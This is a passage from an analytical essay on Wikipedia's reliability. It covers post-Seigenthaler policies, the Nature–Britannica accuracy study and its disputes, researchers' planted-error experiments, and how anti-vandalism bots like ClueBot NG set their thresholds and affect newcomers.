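Wales had set no criteria for judging the experiment. A year later, The Signpost's *The Seigenthaler incident* (2006) quoted his opinion that it "did not achieve the intended effect". In October 2007 Greg Maxwell, the Wikimedia Foundation's volunteer research officer, announced that unregistered users could create articles again for a month, during which he would collect the data that nobody had collected in 2005. The Signpost's *Page creation for unregistered users likely to be reenabled* (2007) reported that some editors objected to the plan and others to his announcing it without asking them. According to kaldari's *History of disabling anonymous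 page creation on English Wikipedia* (2015), the editors then debated the plan without reaching consensus. The restriction, which Wales had imposed without a consensus, therefore stayed.

The rule may also have targeted the wrong people. infoDOCKET's *Research Report Looks at Wikipedia Article Creation Trends* (2014) summarises Wikimedia researchers' comparison of the largest Wikipedia editions. In editions where unregistered people could still create articles, their articles survived at a substantially higher rate than those by newly registered accounts. Some of the unregistered people may have been experienced editors who hadn't logged in, but having an account is evidently a poor sign of quality.

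The English edition tested a stricter rule much more carefully. Editors had voted for it in 2011, but the Foundation had refused to allow it. For six months from 14 September 2017, anyone who didn't meet today's minimum of a four-day-old account and ten edits had to write a new article as a draft and submit it for review. The Foundation then lifted the restriction while editors discussed the results. *ACTRIAL wrap-up* (Kudpung, 2018) summarizes them. Less unsuitable material appeared among the articles, and newcomers were about as active as before and as likely to stay. But much of the reviewing had moved to the drafts, where volunteers struggled with a growing backlog. The researchers had no control group because the rule applied to every new account at once, but it was still a real experiment with published results. In April 2018 editors voted 207 to 26 to make the rule permanent.

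There was some evidence for the minority's view. Kudpung (2018) quotes an administrator, Espresso Addict, who had looked at a small sample of rejected drafts and found that reviewers were turning down promising articles over style. Any editor who comes across a public article can fix its style, but a draft usually has only its author, who doesn't know how. Earlier research summarised by infoDOCKET had found that nearly all articles that began as drafts survived, but that steering newcomers towards drafts appeared to have substantially cut the number of successful articles they produced. Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker likewise concluded in *Accept, decline, postpone* that review before publication made newcomers less productive. These findings are compatible with the trial's, since newcomers can stay just as active while fewer of their articles pass review, as few of Nupedia's did.

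### The policy on living people

Brandt had quarrelled with Wikipedia before he pursued Chase. He had wanted the site to delete its article about him, but Wales had declined, and according to Orlowski several editors had jeered at him. In December 2005 Wikipedia added a page of guidance on biographies of living persons, which The Signpost's *News and notes* (2006) attributes to "the Daniel Brandt situation". The Seigenthaler controversy gave editors another reason to use the guidance, which became policy in July 2006.

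Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy requires editors to remove contentious material about a living person immediately, without discussion, if it has no source or a poor one. The ordinary verifiability policy only allows them to remove doubtful statements that have no source. The stricter rule covers praise as well as accusations, and talk pages as well as articles. Editors who remove such material are exempt from the usual limit on repeated reverts, and administrators can block people who keep putting it back.

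The policy also forbids editors to leave a biography unfair on the grounds that somebody will eventually improve it, a belief McHenry had mocked.

Under this policy, the editor who corrected "early" should have deleted the next sentence. But no policy can ensure that an editor reads that sentence, and this one did not bring more people to obscure pages. False reports also continued to appear on prominent pages. In January 2009 vandals edited the articles on two US senators, Robert Byrd and Edward Kennedy, to say that they had died. That April the Wikimedia Foundation's board acknowledged that some biographies still contained errors and smears.

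### Protection and review

Semi-protection stops unregistered people and new accounts from editing a particular page. Editors approved it almost unanimously in December 2005, but The Signpost's review of the year (2006) connects only the limit on page creation with Seigenthaler. Administrators can also protect a page fully, so that only they can edit it, usually to stop an edit war. Protection is useful for pages that vandals keep returning to, but it could not have helped Seigenthaler, because an administrator has to notice the trouble first.

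A second approach lets people edit but delays showing their changes to readers. The Foundation and its German chapter developed software for this, called Flagged Revisions. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022) explains that the software shows readers the latest version a reviewer has approved, even if there are newer ones. The German edition introduced it in May 2008 and applied it to all its articles. After the false reports about Byrd and Kennedy, Wales urged the English edition to adopt it too.

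Editors of the English Wikipedia wanted a narrower system, called pending changes. Administrators turn it on for selected pages, where readers who aren't logged in don't see edits by new or unregistered users until a reviewer accepts them. The site tried it for two months in 2010. Editors then voted 407 to 217 to keep it, removed it after a long discussion in 2011, and brought it back in 2012. *The future of pending changes* (Whenaxis, 2012) describes the dispute. Supporters liked that it hid vandalism without shutting out well-meaning newcomers. One opponent, SoWhy, pointed out that anybody can soon qualify to edit a semi-protected page, whereas pending changes let a small group decide, without discussion, whether other people's edits were valid.

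Pending changes protection suits rarely edited biographies better than semi-protection does, at least after somebody has found the problem. But by 2021 few biographies of living people had it, and nobody was maintaining the software.

### Deleting unsourced biographies

In January 2010 an administrator called Rdm2376 began deleting biographies of living people that had no sources, were on no editor's watchlist and had not been edited for at least six months. Some administrators joined in, and others tried to stop them. Rdm2376 was blocked and unblocked twice within days. About 50,000 biographies of living people had no sources at the time, according to The Signpost's *BLP deletions cause uproar* (2010).

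Opponents argued that an article without footnotes could still be accurate, and that editors should look for sources before deleting anything. Wales and the Arbitration Committee backed the deletions. The committee commended the administrators for enforcing policy, asked them to be "less chaotic" in future, and granted an amnesty to everyone who had overstepped the rules in the dispute.

In the discussion that followed, editors agreed on an orderly process for deleting unsourced biographies of living people, as The Signpost (2010) reported. Under the present rule, anyone can tag such a biography for deletion. Nobody may remove the tag until the article has a reliable source, and if nobody adds one within seven days, an administrator can delete the page.

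This procedure would have caught Chase's article if someone had found and tagged it. But the rule requires only one source supporting one statement. A footnote for Seigenthaler's job with Robert Kennedy would have stopped the seven-day countdown to deletion, and removing the lie about the assassinations would again have depended on an editor reading the page.

The number of articles of all kinds tagged as unsourced peaked at 314,663 in December 2010 and had fallen to about 39,000 by February 2026, according to The Signpost. Volunteers cleared much of the backlog in organised drives. These figures don't show whether false biographies became rarer, and nobody has a comparable count of those from before and after 2005.

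## Nature's comparison of Wikipedia and Britannica, 2005

A year after McHenry's test of a single article, the science journal *Nature* had experts compare 42 Wikipedia articles with their counterparts on the website of *Encyclopædia Britannica*. It published the results on 14 December 2005, two weeks after Seigenthaler's column, and news organisations around the world reported that Wikipedia was almost as accurate as *Britannica*. *Britannica*'s publisher demanded a retraction, but *Nature* did not issue one.

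### Design and result

*Nature*'s news staff ran the test. Each reporter listed 10 to 15 scientific terms from the field they covered, without first checking either encyclopedia. According to the journal's account, which Wikipedia's external peer review page quotes, the staff then dropped any term that *Britannica* had no entry for, and any whose two entries were "vastly different in length". They sent 50 pairs of articles to experts, one expert per pair, without saying which encyclopedia each article came from, and received 42 usable reviews.

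The experts looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements, which *Nature* added together and called inaccuracies. From the reviews, its staff counted 162 in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, or 3.9 per article against 2.9, so Wikipedia had about a third more. Only eight were serious, such as misinterpretations of important concepts, with four in each encyclopedia.

The Signpost reported in *Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica* (2005) that *Britannica* had fewer errors in 22 of the pairs, Wikipedia had fewer in 10, and they tied in the other 10. The worst article in the sample was Wikipedia's on Dmitri Mendeleev, the chemist who helped create the periodic table. Michael Gordin, a historian who had written a book about Mendeleev, found 19 errors in it and 8 in *Britannica*'s.

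Hiding the source was the best feature of the design, because a scientist who expected Wikipedia to be bad could not simply mark it down. It may not have worked perfectly, since several people told The Signpost that a reader could probably have guessed the source from the text, and some of *Nature*'s reviewers found the Wikipedia article badly organised and confusing.

### Britannica's objections

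Encyclopædia Britannica replied three months later with a 20-page open letter, *Fatally Flawed* (2006). The company emailed 5,000 customers a link to the letter and planned half-page newspaper advertisements, according to The Signpost's *Britannica responds to Nature* (2006). *Nature* (2006) rejected the letter's accusations the next day and later answered them point by point.

Some of the text came from outside the encyclopedia proper. The articles on Dolly the sheep, the scientist Stephen Wolfram and the environmental critic Bjørn Lomborg were from *Britannica* yearbooks, and the one on ethanol was from an edition for younger readers. *Nature* answered that it had set out to compare websites, and that a search of *Britannica*'s site returned these pages. This is a good defense of the study as a test of what readers would have found online in 2005, but the news reports were about the encyclopedia,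 and a yearbook entry from 1998 is weak evidence about the encyclopedia. The company also said that one comment on ethanol referred to text it had never published anywhere. *Nature* checked the email it had sent the reviewer and denied this. Outsiders couldn't settle the matter because *Nature* refused to release the full reviews, saying it had promised the reviewers confidentiality.

Other reviewers saw only part of an article. The reviewer of *Britannica*'s 6,000-word article on lipids received only its 350-word introduction, then complained that it did not mention saturated fats or how lipids assemble into membranes. Encyclopædia Britannica said the rest of the article covered these points. *Nature* said that it had compared summaries with summaries, had used excerpts from both encyclopedias, and had taken care not to count the omission of details that nobody would expect in a summary.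 Encyclopædia Britannica's objection still stands, because *Nature* doesn't seem to have taken enough care, at least with the lipids article.

*Britannica* also objected that *Nature* had given reviewers stitched-together text. For the aldol reaction, a way of joining carbon compounds, *Nature*'s staff combined passages from two *Britannica* articles and added a linking phrase of their own. The reviewer listed four errors, the first being that the text confused two different reactions. *Nature* conceded that the splicing might have misled the reviewer, but said that two of the four errors were factual and unrelated to the splicing.

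Wikipedia's editors tabulated the errors for each pair, so the totals can be recalculated without the disputed pairs. The open letter identifies at least ten pairs in which the *Britannica* text was a yearbook entry, a children's article, an excerpt or a splice. Without those ten, the count is 130 errors in Wikipedia and 92 in *Britannica* over 32 pairs. Wikipedia then has 41 percent more errors than *Britannica* instead of 32 percent more, which is worse for Wikipedia but does not change the overall finding.

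The company's most interesting complaint was that *Nature* had not checked its reviewers' claims. One reviewer said that *Britannica* had misspelled the Italian town of Crotone, but it hadn't. Another corrected the date of an academic appointment of the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, and the company said the correction was wrong. *Nature* admitted that it had not checked such claims, but argued that reviewers who did not know which article was which would have made as many mistakes about one encyclopedia as about the other. Wikipedia's article on Mendeleev supports this argument, because it may have been marked down for something that was arguably right. Gordin counted it as an error that the article called Mendeleev the 14th child rather than the 13th. *Britannica* had called him the 17th, and in defending itself the company reported that scholars disagree about whether he was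 the 13th or 14th surviving child.

*Nature* concluded that individual mistakes would average out and that the overall results would stand. Mistaken complaints that fall equally on both encyclopedias do leave the gap between the totals unchanged, but they make the ratio look closer to even than it is. If, for illustration, 50 of the complaints against each encyclopedia were mistaken, the real counts would be 112 and 73. The gap would still be 39, but Wikipedia would have 53 percent more errors than *Britannica* instead of 32 percent more. Nobody knows how many complaints were mistaken. Although *Britannica*'s publisher had every reason to dispute as many as it could, it disputed fewer than half of the 123 errors attributed to it and said it had corrected the genuine ones.

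Many of the disputed items were omissions. One reviewer wanted a chemical equation in the article on the Haber process for making ammonia, and another wanted more of the physicist Paul Dirac's discoveries in an article of 825 words. Encyclopædia Britannica called these editorial decisions about what a general reader needs. *Nature* had said in its supplementary notes that it discarded omissions only a specialist would mind, but it evidently kept some. The company was right on this point, because leaving out an equation is a different kind of fault from getting a date wrong, and readers can't work out from a combined total how many false statements they are likely to meet.

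*Britannica* also accused *Nature* of failing to separate major errors from minor ones, which was untrue, since the article had reported the eight serious ones. It objected too to the claim under the headline that Wikipedia "comes close" to *Britannica* in the accuracy of its science entries. *Nature* thought this a reasonable description of four errors against three. The description was generous, because a third more errors is a substantial difference, but the article gave the figures, so readers could judge for themselves.

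*Nature* had already put *Britannica* ahead, and almost every objection that holds up would improve *Britannica*'s score, so the two sides were arguing about how large its lead was.

### What 42 pairs can show

*Britannica*'s lead is less certain than it looks from the totals. It had fewer errors in 22 of the 32 pairs that weren't ties. If the two encyclopedias were equally accurate, so that each of those pairs was equally likely to favor either one, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in twenty. Wikipedia averaged 0.9 more errors per article, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true gaps that fit the data) from about 0 to 1.8. Without the Mendeleev pair, the interval includes zero. *Britannica* was probably more accurate on topics like these, but 42 pairs are too few to show by how much.

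They show even less about serious errors. The tie at four each was good publicity for Wikipedia, but even if one encyclopedia made serious errors twice as often as the other, a total of eight would be split evenly between them about one time in six.

The averages also don't measure accuracy on an absolute scale. Reagle (2005), in *Nature's Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis*, noticed that topics with many errors in Wikipedia tended to have many in *Britannica* too, with a correlation of 0.57. The article on the Cambrian explosion, the rapid appearance of new animal groups over 500 million years ago, had 11 errors in Wikipedia and 10 in *Britannica*. The subject may be hard to write about, or its reviewer may have been unusually strict, but we can't tell which with only one reviewer per topic. A second reviewer for each pair of articles would have shown how far experts agree on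 what counts as an error. The dispute with *Britannica* suggests that they often disagree.

Article length causes a further problem. Here is a hypothetical example of two articles on the same subject:

| Hypothetical example | Short article | Long article |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 500 | 1,000 |
| False statements | 1 | 4 |
| Omissions | 2 | 0 |
| Errors per article | 3 | 4 |
| Errors per 1,000 words | 6 | 4 |
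| False statements per 1,000 words | 2 | 4 |

The short article has fewer errors in total but more per word, and it does better again if one counts only false statements. A longer article has more room for false statements but is less likely to leave something out. The right measure therefore depends on the reader. Someone who reads all of the long article will encounter four false statements, while someone looking for a fact that the short article omits will get no help from it.

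Wikipedia's editors tried this calculation on the real articles within hours of *Nature*'s report. By their count, the Wikipedia articles were about twice as long in total as *Britannica*'s and had 3.6 errors per 1,000 words, against 5.4 in *Britannica*. These figures are unreliable because *Nature* had said that the articles it sent out were of roughly equal length, and the editors had counted the words in that day's versions without knowing which ones the reviewers had read. Steven G. Johnson, who did much of the counting, at first missed parts of some *Britannica* articles that ran over several pages. After correcting this, he was still "mystified" by some of the differences. In his count, Wikipedia's article on West Nile virus was five times as long as *Britannica*'s.

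The way *Nature* chose its topics limits the result more than the sample size does. A larger sample drawn in the same way would still have covered only science, and only subjects that *Britannica* also covered. In *Qualität der Wikipedia*, Hammwöhner, Fuchs and colleagues (2007) drew random articles from the German Wikipedia until they had 50 whose subjects were also in *Brockhaus*, the leading German encyclopedia. This took 205 draws, so about three-quarters of the articles had no counterpart and could not have been tested in a head-to-head comparison.

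They also explain how the *Nature* study and the Seigenthaler affair could both reflect Wikipedia accurately. A study like *Nature*'s estimates the quality of an average article, while the press reports the worst ones. People expect even the worst article in a traditional encyclopedia to meet some minimum standard, which an average doesn't measure. A false biography that almost nobody reads would hardly have affected *Nature*'s totals even if the reporters had happened to choose it.

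### Other comparisons

In October 2004, a year before *Nature*'s comparison, the German computer magazine *c't* compared the German Wikipedia with the digital editions of *Brockhaus* and Microsoft's *Encarta*. *Experts report*, a weblog post on the test, describes how the magazine chose an easy, a moderate and a difficult topic in each of 22 subjects. Experts then rated the 66 articles from each encyclopedia for correctness, completeness and comprehensibility. Wikipedia came first with 3.6 points out of 5, followed by *Brockhaus* with 3.3 and *Encarta* with 3.1. This fixed scheme for choosing topics across all fields was better than *Nature*'s method. But because the score combined three qualities, it can't show whether Wikipedia won on correctness or completeness. In 2007 *c't* repeated the exercise with four encyclopedias, looking closely at 56 topics. This time it addressed accuracy directly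 and reported that it had not found more errors in Wikipedia than in its commercial rivals.

Thoroughness could well have been part of it. Hammwöhner's three co-authors compared 100 pairs of articles from the German Wikipedia and *Brockhaus*, and agreed unanimously that Wikipedia's was more complete in 59 cases and *Brockhaus*'s in 17. They knew which encyclopedia each article came from, which weakens this evidence. Counting references required less judgement, and they found that 80 of the *Brockhaus* articles cited no sources, against 40 of Wikipedia's. The Wikipedia articles had 344 references and the *Brockhaus* articles had 81. Hammwöhner and colleagues did not test accuracy, but a reader who doubted a statement was more likely to find a source to check in Wikipedia.

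*Can History be Open Source?*, Roy Rosenzweig's study of Wikipedia's coverage of American history, is the most informative of the early comparisons, because he was a historian and said exactly what was wrong. He read 25 Wikipedia biographies and found clear factual errors in 4. He also found errors in at least 3 of 10 biographies in *Encarta*, and in 1 of 25 in *American National Biography Online*, a specialist work written largely by professional historians. Most of Wikipedia's errors were small. Its long article on Franklin Roosevelt had several, including a statement that the Supreme Court struck down the National Industrial Recovery Act in 1937 rather than 1935. The one error he found in the specialist work was the date of the physicist I. I. Rabi's doctorate, which Wikipedia had right.

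Rosenzweig alone read the 25 biographies, and he knew which encyclopedia each came from, so his counts can't rank encyclopedias that differ by only a few percentage points. His judgements of the writing are more useful. Wikipedia's survey of the United States between 1918 and 1945 did not mention the Harlem Renaissance, the Ku Klux Klan or votes for women. Its article on the history of American women omitted the Nineteenth Amendment, which gave them the vote. Wikipedia gave the cultural history of the United States one banal sentence and the history of the country's postage stamps 3,100 words. He thought that broad synthesis is hard to write collaboratively, and that volunteers write about what interests them, which is often not what interests historians. Even in the good biographies the prose was choppy. The article on Abraham Lincoln had no factual errors but was much duller than the historian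 James McPherson's in the specialist work.

An error count would miss nearly all of this. The article on the interwar years might have scored quite well in a test like *Nature*'s, depending on how many of its omissions the reviewer thought critical.

Wikipedia did best on subjects that change quickly. In 2006 the BBC magazine *Focus* asked a virologist to compare four encyclopedias on the H5N1 strain of bird flu. He judged Wikipedia's article the most up to date but found errors in its section on terminology, according to The Signpost's *Focus comparison* (2006). *Nature* had not considered how current the articles were, but Michael Twidale, an information scientist it interviewed, thought speed was Wikipedia's greatest strength.

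Later researchers mostly chose narrower subjects. Comparisons of cancer articles in 2011 and mental health articles in 2012 found that Wikipedia was about as accurate as professional references but harder to read. In studies from 2012 and 2014, researchers at Harvard Business School found Wikipedia significantly more biased than *Britannica*, but attributed this more to the length of its articles than to slanted editing. Here too, counting per article or per word affects the result.

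On this evidence, Wikipedia was already good at names, dates and well-defined scientific topics by the mid-2000s, but poor at organisation, proportion and anything that needed one writer to take a broad view. The science communicator Jonathan Jarry pointed out in 2024 that nearly every scientific paper on Wikipedia's reliability had cited the *Nature* study, and that such research offers only a snapshot. The study's results went out of date very quickly. Wikipedia's editors had dealt with every error on *Nature*'s list by 25 January 2006, 42 days after publication, according to The Signpost's *Errors remedied* (2006). *Britannica*'s publisher had commissioned and published a new article on Mendeleev by the time it released its open letter that March.

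## Planted errors and a bot outage: how false edits are caught

*Nature*'s reviewers saw each article at a single moment, so they couldn't tell how long its errors had been there, or how soon somebody would have fixed them if the journal had published nothing. Wikipedia's defenders had always based their case on errors being fixed quickly.

The earliest evidence comes from 2003, when researchers at IBM found that vandalism was "usually repaired extremely quickly", according to doc.surf's *Reliability of Wikipedia*, a copy of Wikipedia's own article. But vandalism is the easiest damage to spot, since anyone can see that a page full of obscenities is wrong. A study of repairs also leaves out errors that nobody has repaired yet. It would have missed the false biography of Seigenthaler, for example, until it was corrected in September 2005. To measure how well editors catch plausible errors,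 researchers had to plant some themselves.

### Fibs about philosophers

In 2004, Alexander Halavais, an assistant professor, used a pseudonymous account to add 13 false claims to various Wikipedia articles. He wrote, for example, that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years, and that the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for editing. He expected the obscure claims to survive for some time, but editors removed all 13 within three hours and told him off for making things up, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick*.

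By contrast, the writer Dan Tynan added one harmless made-up detail to a technology executive's biography, and it remained for three months, through nearly 200 edits.

P. D. Magnus, a philosopher at the University at Albany, thought both stories were extreme and ran a more careful test, which he published in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008). In November and December 2007 he inserted 36 "fibs" into articles on philosophers, most of them invented details about the philosophers' lives. He spread them out so that an editor who found one would be less likely to find the rest, and he removed any that remained after 48 hours.

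Magnus's *Fibs in Wikipedia* gives the raw data for 36 fibs. Editors removed 15, flagged 3 as doubtful but left the text in place, and did not touch the other 18. They caught 16 fibs within nine hours, but only 2 of the remaining 20 in the next 39 hours. A false statement that survived the first nine hours was therefore likely to survive the next day as well.

Some of the catches were not independent. An editor who removed a claim that Carl Hempel used to whittle at departmental colloquia also removed the next two fibs, on Montaigne and Thomas Aquinas. In *On Trusting Wikipedia*, Magnus (2009) calls this an association effect, in which someone notices one bad edit, looks up the same person's other changes, and undoes them all. After adjusting for this and other factors, he counted 10 of 28 fibs, or 36 percent, as corrected or flagged within 48 hours.

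The same effect explains why editors caught all 13 of Halavais's errors. Suppose each error had a 36 percent chance of being noticed on its own. The chance of editors separately noticing all 13 would be 0.36 to the power of 13, or less than one in 500,000. But the chance of their noticing at least one would be 1 minus 0.64 to the power of 13, or more than 99 percent, and one was enough to expose the rest because all 13 came from the same account. Halavais's result applies to vandals who make many edits from one account, while Magnus's figure is a better guide to honest mistakes or hoaxers who work slowly. Magnus knew an eight-year-old boy who practised creative writing by adding fictions to Wikipedia, only a few articles in an evening.

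Magnus repeated the experiment 15 years later and got "surprisingly similar results" (*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, Magnus 2023). By then Wikipedia had much better software for detecting vandalism but had lost many of its editors. These changes may have offset each other, but more likely neither has much effect on whether a made-up sentence about a philosopher's hobbies is caught.

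### Why half of them survived

Many of the fibs that survived in 2007 sounded like things one might read in a biography. Leibniz, who worked on binary numbers, supposedly wrote manuscripts in a binary shorthand. Rudolf Carnap and his colleagues supposedly invented a card game. But plausibility can't be the whole explanation, because editors also left in a claim that J. M. E. McTaggart had collected the sword that cut off Tycho Brahe's nose. A harmless fib about Norman Malcolm and orchids was removed after five hours because the person who added it had also edited the page on George Santayana.

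Editors did not need to know that a fib was false to remove it. The editor who deleted the fib about Michel Foucault and art therapy, after three minutes, sent an automated warning about adding material without a reliable source. Another removed an insulting nickname for Martin Heidegger as "undue weight to trivial assertion", which would have been a fair objection if the nickname had been real. Wikipedia's content policies give editors who know nothing about philosophy a reason to remove such claims. But a false sentence with a respectable-looking footnote might have satisfied the first editor.

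Luck also helped editors catch one of the planted errors. About 52 hours after Magnus claimed that David Hume had wrestled with sportsmen in Bristol, a vandal filled part of the article with sexual nonsense. The editor who removed it noticed the wrestling claim and asked for a citation two minutes later.

In *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, a publisher's comment on the experiment, Kent Anderson (2008) found the results rather reassuring and noted that the median correction took two and a quarter hours. That median covers only the fibs that editors caught. The median for all 36 can't be much less than 48 hours, since half were still untouched when Magnus removed them. Anderson also noted that corrections took about twice as long on a group of less prominent articles. Magnus warned against applying his 36 percent to other subjects. Many of his philosophers are famous, so the correction rate on obscure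 pages could well be lower.

### From filters to readers

A false edit has several chances to be caught. *Explore activity at different levels of patrolling on Wikipedia*, a 2025 research plan by Wikimedia researchers on Wikimedia Phabricator, sorts them by speed.

Edit filters act first, before an edit is public. A filter is a rule, such as a pattern that matches common obscenities, that Wikipedia's software applies when somebody tries to save a change. It can warn the person or refuse the edit. Someone whose edit is refused can report the refusal as a mistake, according to *Wichtige Fragen*, a researcher's working notes on the system. Filters are crude, but useful against vandals who keep making the same kind of edit.

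A newer, gentler check prompts people who add new text without a footnote to supply one before publishing. *Reference Check AB Test Analysis* describes a controlled trial on several editions, in which people who saw the prompt were 2.2 times as likely to publish new text that had a reference and survived for 48 hours. Editors also reverted 8.6 percent less of the new material. The prompt helps honest people who don't know the rules, but a hoaxer can ignore it or invent a source.

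Bots act next, usually within seconds of publication. A bot is a program that edits without a person approving each change. In 2006 an administrator called Tawker built the first anti-vandalism bot, after a group of vandals inserted the cartoon character Squidward all over the encyclopedia.

After the bots, volunteers patrol a page that lists the latest changes to all Wikipedia articles. They often use a program such as Huggle, which queues suspicious edits and lets the patroller accept or revert each with one click. Since November 2015, a scoring service called ORES has helped them choose which edits to check. Its developers trained it on editors' past assessments, and it gives every edit a predicted probability of being damaging, as Techdirt explains. ORES doesn't change anything itself. "It is the human editors who decide", says Richard Nevell of Wikimedia UK in the University of Edinburgh's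 *Wikipedia at 24* (2025). Because a person makes the final decision, patrollers can check edits that are only slightly suspicious, which a bot should leave alone.

An edit that patrollers miss still appears on the watchlists of people who follow the page. These followers are more likely than patrollers to know the subject, so on pages that have them, they are probably the best defence against a plausible falsehood. If no follower catches the error, Wikipedia depends on a reader noticing it, which may take days or years.

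New edits get most of this attention. On a busy site, a change soon drops down the list of recent changes, and watchlists also show recent activity. That would explain why editors caught nearly all of Magnus's detected fibs within the first nine hours.

### How ClueBot NG draws the line

The best-known bot on the English edition is ClueBot NG, which volunteer programmers introduced in 2010. Earlier bots looked for blacklisted words and caught only 5 to 10 percent of vandalism, according to the bot's own Wikipedia page, *User:ClueBot NG*. ClueBot NG instead learned from a large set of edits that people had sorted into vandalism and constructive changes.

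One part of the program counts how often each word and two-word phrase appears in the two groups. A word or phrase common in vandalism raises an edit's score, and one that vandals rarely use lowers it. A neural network then combines these results with many other statistics about the edit into one score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the edit more closely resembles past vandalism.

To set the threshold above which the bot reverts an edit, its operators choose the largest share of constructive edits they are willing to see it revert by mistake. The software then calculates the lowest threshold that stays within that limit. It does this on edits that were not used for training, because a program can look more accurate than it is on examples it has already learned.

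The table uses a hypothetical test set of 100,000 edits, with 90,000 constructive edits and 10,000 cases of vandalism. The thresholds and counts are invented, but the middle two rows use the catch rates that the bot's operators give for those false-alarm rates.

| Hypothetical threshold | Constructive edits reverted | False-alarm rate | Vandalism reverted | Share of vandalism caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
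| 0.50 | 1,800 | 2% | 8,500 | 85% |
| 0.80 | 225 | 0.25% | 5,500 | 55% |
| 0.90 | 90 | 0.1% | 4,000 | 40% |
| 0.97 | 9 | 0.01% | 1,500 | 15% |

A cap of 0.1 percent sets the threshold at 0.90. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 would catch another 1,500 acts of vandalism but also revert 135 more constructive edits. In November 2010 one of the bot's programmers, Crispy1989, defended a cap of 0.25 percent as "an acceptable price for eliminating over 50% of vandalism", in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010). The bot's operators later lowered the cap to 0.1 percent, accepting that the bot would miss about 60 percent of vandalism.

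The false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent is the share of good edits that the bot reverts, not the share of its reverts that are wrong. In the example, the bot makes 4,090 reverts and 90 of them are mistakes, about one in 45. If only 2,000 of the 100,000 edits were vandalism, the same settings would produce 800 correct reverts and 98 mistaken ones, so about one in 9 would be wrong. As vandalism becomes rarer, mistakes make up a larger share of the bot's reverts. As further safeguards, its operators have it skip people on a list of trusted users and most people with a good record, and it normally won't revert the same person on the same page twice in a day.

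The Wikimedia Foundation more recently built a similar tool, Automoderator. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's staff estimated that a score of 0.65 on one of its models corresponded to an error rate of about 10 percent, and a score of 0.87 to about 1 percent.

Neither program checks claims against sources. ClueBot NG scores an edit by how closely it resembles earlier vandalism, and the claim about Leibniz's shorthand resembles an ordinary sentence about Leibniz. Any threshold that caught it would also catch a great many true sentences.

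### When the bot went down

In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG stopped working four times, for days or weeks each time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these outages as a natural experiment, comparing what happened to edits while the bot was down and while it was running. Four outages are better evidence than one, because a single outage might have coincided with a school holiday or a big news story.

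When ClueBot NG was down, the time it took to revert an edit almost doubled. People and other programs at first reverted a smaller share of the edits made during the outages, but they eventually made up the difference.

How much this matters depends on how many people see the damage. The bot's median time to revert was 5 seconds. On a page with 12 views a minute, an obscenity that lasts 5 seconds reaches about one reader, and one that lasts ten minutes reaches 120. The bot also frees patrollers for harder cases, though the outages were probably too short to show how months without it would affect volunteers' patience. Aaron Halfaker, quoted in *This machine kills trolls*, believed such tools had "saved Wikipedia from a sad defeat at the hands of random people". Between 2003 and 2006, the chance that a visitor would land on a damaged page was a few in a thousand, but it was growing exponentially.

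The outages tell us little about plausible falsehoods, since ClueBot NG would have missed most of those anyway.

The bot has since become much less active, without anyone planning it. It made 1,500 to 2,500 reverts a day from 2010 to early 2013, but only 150 to 200 a day from September 2022 to June 2023 (Samwalton9-WMF, 2023, *What is the monthly edit rate of ClueBot NG?*). Its maintainer said that, as far as he knew, nobody had retrained the model since Wikipedia approved it. He suspected that a move to new servers in 2022 had limited its capacity, but most of the decline came earlier. Filters and page protection may have taken over some of the work, or people may be vandalising less. Other editors undid about 16 percent of the bot's reverts in its early days and about 8 percent by June 2023. Not all of the undone reverts were mistakes, but there is no sign that the model has become more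 error-prone.

### The cost to newcomers

Wikipedia's defences also catch people who mean well. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, randomly sampled 100 new editors from each half-year from 2001 to 2011. Raters, who weren't shown the date, judged from each newcomer's first editing session whether they were trying to help. From 2006 onward, the share who were trying to help held fairly steady at around 80 percent, so Wikipedia was not simply attracting worse newcomers.

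In the first half of 2006, 6.1 percent of well-meaning newcomers to Wikipedia had an edit reverted in their first session. A year later, 18.2 percent did. The share who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6 to 11.7 percent over the same year and did not recover.

Halfaker and colleagues concluded that rejection was driving good newcomers away, and their statistical model partly supports this. Well-meaning newcomers who were reverted in their first session had about 40 percent lower odds of staying, after adjusting for the year and how much they had edited. But the direct effect is too small to explain the collapse in survival. The share of well-meaning newcomers who were reverted rose by about 12 percentage points, and only about a quarter of those extra people would have stayed without the revert. Even if the revert had made all of them leave, survival would have fallen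 by only about 3 percentage points, and it fell by 14. Deleted articles and later reverts must account for some of the rest. The model also shows a yearly decline in survival that it doesn't explain. Possible causes include longer rulebooks, more complete articles and competition from other websites.

The tools made rejection less personal. By 2010, patrollers and bots used them for 40 percent of the reverts of well-meaning newcomers' edits, up from none in 2006. When newcomers raised a revert on the talk page, experienced editors who had reverted by hand replied to 56 percent of them in 2010, but those using Huggle replied to an average of 7 percent. Over the years, 918 new editors tried to start a discussion with a bot, which wasn't programmed to answer.

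ClueBot NG can't have caused the initial fall, which came more than three years before anyone switched it on. People made most of the tool-assisted reverts, using programs that offered two quick choices, accept or reject. Neither suits a clumsy but useful edit, which somebody needs to spend ten minutes fixing.

In March 2007 the English edition had 56,400 active editors (those with at least five edits a month). MIT Technology Review's *The Decline of Wikipedia* (2013) gives a lower peak of just over 51,000, and 31,000 for summer 2013.

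Fewer new people are joining, too. The Signpost reported in January 2026 that new registrations had dropped from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while the volume of edits had risen by 37 percent. About 19 percent of all new active editors on the English edition come through the programs of a single organisation, Wiki Education, according to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*.

Halfaker told MIT Technology Review that Wikipedia probably still had enough defences to control vandalism, but that the harder work of improving and updating articles was more likely to suffer. That work includes reading neglected pages closely enough to notice false statements.

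### What slips through

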